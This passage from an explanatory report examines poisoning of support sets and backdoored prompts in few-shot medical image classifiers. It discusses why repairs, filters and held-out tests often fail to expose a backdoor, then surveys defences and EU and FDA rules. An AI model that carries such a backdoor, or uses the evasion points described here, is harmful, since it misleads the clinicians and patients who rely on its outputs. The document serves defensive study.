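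The repair learns a new prompt from a small set of clean labelled images and pushes its class vectors away from those of the suspect prompt. It worked well for MedCLIP on COVID, but in three of the seven cases above the attack remained more than half as successful as before. One possible reason is that the mark also acts as an ordinary evasion attack on the frozen image encoder, which a new prompt can't change. A hospital with enough clean labelled images could also discard the suspect prompt and train its own.

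Blurring or compressing the images before classification was less effective. For MedCLIP on COVID, no such filter brought the attack's success rate below 52%. Looking for a suspicious group of similar images may not work either, because the marked images did not form a single cluster in the image encoder's output.

Other fields provide similar evidence. Chen and colleagues' backdoor spread through a shared face recogniser, and Nassiri and colleagues planted one in the context of a model that detects malicious network traffic. Adaptive control is harder to assess. Agarwal and colleagues list autonomous driving and legged robots among the applications of meta-learning, but the poisoning experiments above mostly concern classifiers. A robot's mistake also changes what its sensors record next, so one bad adaptation could have effects that a classification benchmark can't measure.

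### The worst plausible support set

In experiments on MAML and prototypical networks, a bad support set could push accuracy below chance, but most of these experiments used benchmark photographs. Someone has to attack the actual system to learn what could happen with scans. The developer is best placed to do this because searching for harmful examples takes many labelled images. Agarwal and colleagues used 600 per class, far more than a hospital would have for a rare condition.

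The test should give the attacker the same access that real suppliers have. If one outside source contributes a fifth of the support set, the developer can alter that fifth on many practice tasks and record the accuracy on each class. The developer should also repeat the search for harmful changes with more steps and new starting points, and treat the result as a lower limit on the possible damage.

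These practice tasks use classes for which the developer already has data, and it is not known how well the results predict the damage on a new condition. They may predict it poorly, since Agarwal and colleagues' adversarial training helped on the training classes but not on new ones.

### Checking an adapted model with labelled cases

A hospital can also test each adapted model on labelled scans that were not in its support set. These scans must come from a source the hospital trusts, because a supplier who can poison the support set could otherwise tamper with the test scans too.

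Suppose a model normally classifies 66.5% of queries correctly, as MAML did after ten adaptation steps, and a heavy attack reduces this to 22.8%. The hospital tests the model on seven labelled cases and raises an alarm if it gets two or fewer right. Seven cases are enough to catch the attack 80% of the time (80% power), while raising a false alarm on a sound model 4.6% of the time.

Smaller attacks require many more cases. With $p_0$ for the normal accuracy and $p_1$ for the accuracy under attack, the number required for the same error rates is approximately

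$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

Halving the difference between the two accuracies roughly quadruples the number of cases, because the difference is in the denominator of a fraction that is squared.

| Situation | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy attack on MAML | 66.5% | 22.8% | 7 |
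| One of five classes fails completely | 66.5% | 53.2% | 81 |
| MAML, one image in 25 altered | 66.5% | 56.6% | 145 |
| Backdoored prompt, BioMedCLIP on COVID | 84.3% | 84.1% | About 205,000 |

Detecting the damage from an attack as small as one altered image takes about 145 labelled cases, nearly six times as many as the support set contains. Few-shot learning is meant to avoid the need for that many labels, and a user who had them could instead add most of them to the support set or train a conventional classifier.

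The calculation also assumes that the hospital knows the normal accuracy for this task, which it usually won't, because some tasks are harder than others. In Agarwal and colleagues' 5-shot tests of MAML on mini-ImageNet, accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.9 points across tasks. If accuracies were spread that widely around 66.5%, accuracy would be 56.6% or less on about one unpoisoned task in ten. The hospital then couldn't distinguish a mild attack from a hard task by accuracy alone, however many cases it tested.

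A fixed minimum avoids this problem. The hospital decides in advance what accuracy it needs and rejects any adapted model that falls short, without determining whether an attack was the cause. The test still needs enough cases to distinguish an acceptable model from one slightly below the minimum.

Testing each class separately takes far fewer labelled cases to find a class that fails completely. Suppose the hospital labels four test cases for each of five classes and raises an alarm if the model gets all four cases of any class wrong. If every class has a normal accuracy of 66.5%, a sound model triggers a false alarm about 6% of the time. A model that always fails on one class triggers the alarm every time. This test uses 20 cases, while detecting the same fault from average accuracy takes 81. It is less effective when a class gets worse without failing completely, and it gives more false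 alarms when some classes are naturally difficult.

Neither kind of test is likely to expose a backdoor, because ordinary test cases don't carry the mark. Testing on the 205,000 cases in the table would at most reveal the small difference in clean accuracy between the two prompts, which may have nothing to do with the backdoor. On RSNA18, BioMedCLIP was more accurate with the backdoored prompt than with the clean one. The hospital would have to guess the mark or know that it can trust whoever trained the model.

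### The options and their costs

| Option | Main benefit | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted sources | Keeps most attackers away from the support set | Staff time, and no protection from a flawed shared model |
| More examples per class | Dilutes a fixed number of bad examples | More labels, with little benefit if the attacker's share stays the same |
| Trimmed distances | Guarantees the answer against a limited number of bad examples | At least three examples per class, most of them clean |
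| Freezing the feature extractor | Stops support images from changing the shared features | Preserves any backdoor already in the extractor |
| A human decision on uncertain cases | Catches some errors before they do harm | Staff time, and no protection from confident errors |
| No adaptation after approval | Closes the support set as an entry point | The system can't learn new classes or follow changes |

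Vetting sources and trimming distances complement each other, because vetting makes it more likely that most examples of each class are clean, and trimming limits the damage when a few bad ones get through. In Wang and colleagues' tests, FCert was as accurate on clean data as standard few-shot methods, so the protection has little downside beyond needing extra examples. FCert also works when the extractor is a commercial service available only over the internet. Wang and colleagues applied it to text with extractors from Google and OpenAI.

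Collecting more examples improves worst-case accuracy only slightly. When Agarwal and colleagues doubled the support set from five to ten images per class, R2-D2's worst accuracy on mini-ImageNet rose from 12.0% to 15.8%. But their search selected every image in the support set, and extra examples help more against an attacker who controls only one.

Freezing the extractor is a good choice only if the hospital trusts the extractor, and freezing doesn't protect the parts that still change. Khan and colleagues kept every encoder frozen in their experiments, and their attack still worked because it was in the prompt.

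Sending only uncertain cases to a doctor can miss errors, because a poisoned model can be confidently wrong, and a backdoor is designed to make it so. A better rule would use a certificate to refer every scan for which a given number of altered examples might change the answer. In the tiered-ImageNet test from the LeFCert paper, FCert classified 92% of queries correctly and certified 70% as correct despite three altered pictures. At those rates, a doctor would review between 22 and 30% of cases. LeFCert, which also uses the names of the classes, would reduce this to between 6 and 8%. Neither rule would catch a backdoor in the extractor.

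Without adaptation, a system can't learn the rare condition that the hospital wanted it for. As a compromise, staff can adapt the model offline, test it and release it as a fixed version. This gives them time to check the examples and withdraw a bad model, but it loses much of the speed of few-shot learning. The delay may matter little for a condition that changes over months, but it could matter a great deal when new malicious software is attacking a network.

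### European and American rules

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their safeguards must include measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. These categories include tampered feature extractors and altered queries.

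The wording applies less obviously to support sets. An in-context learner doesn't train on its context in the usual sense, so a lawyer might dispute whether a false row counts as poisoned training data. The general duty to resist outside interference should still apply, but it is less clear whether that duty covers a customer or partner who has permission to supply examples and supplies bad ones. The article also has a rule for systems that keep learning after release, but it concerns feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

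These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, set new dates for the high-risk rules. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers medical devices. A system already in use on the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A few-shot learner could therefore have to comply once it is taught a new class, if that counts as such a change. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

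In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get planned changes to an AI device approved in advance. The plan describes the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their risks. The manufacturer then doesn't have to submit a new application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

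The FDA's 2024 edition of the same guidance allows for automatic changes and for changes that differ between hospitals or even patients. It suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on automatic updates. A plan for a system that adapts to each hospital's scanner could therefore qualify. The few-shot learner's main attraction is its ability to learn new classes, but a plan to let hospitals add new diseases probably would not qualify, because planned changes should generally stay within the device's authorised medical uses.

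The recommended tests resemble the held-out check described above. The manufacturer keeps test data separate from training data and sets the acceptance criteria before making a change. If the modified device fails the tests and the manufacturer can't fix the problem, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. The guidance also recommends that test data generally come from several sites that didn't supply training data. A model adapted to one hospital would need to be tested on cases from that hospital as well, because results from other sites are weak evidence of whether the local adaptation worked.

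Manufacturers should compare each new version with the original device as well as with the version before it. The comparison with the original could expose a slow attack. If every update lowered accuracy by one percentage point, each change would look harmless, but after ten updates the device would be ten points less accurate than the original.
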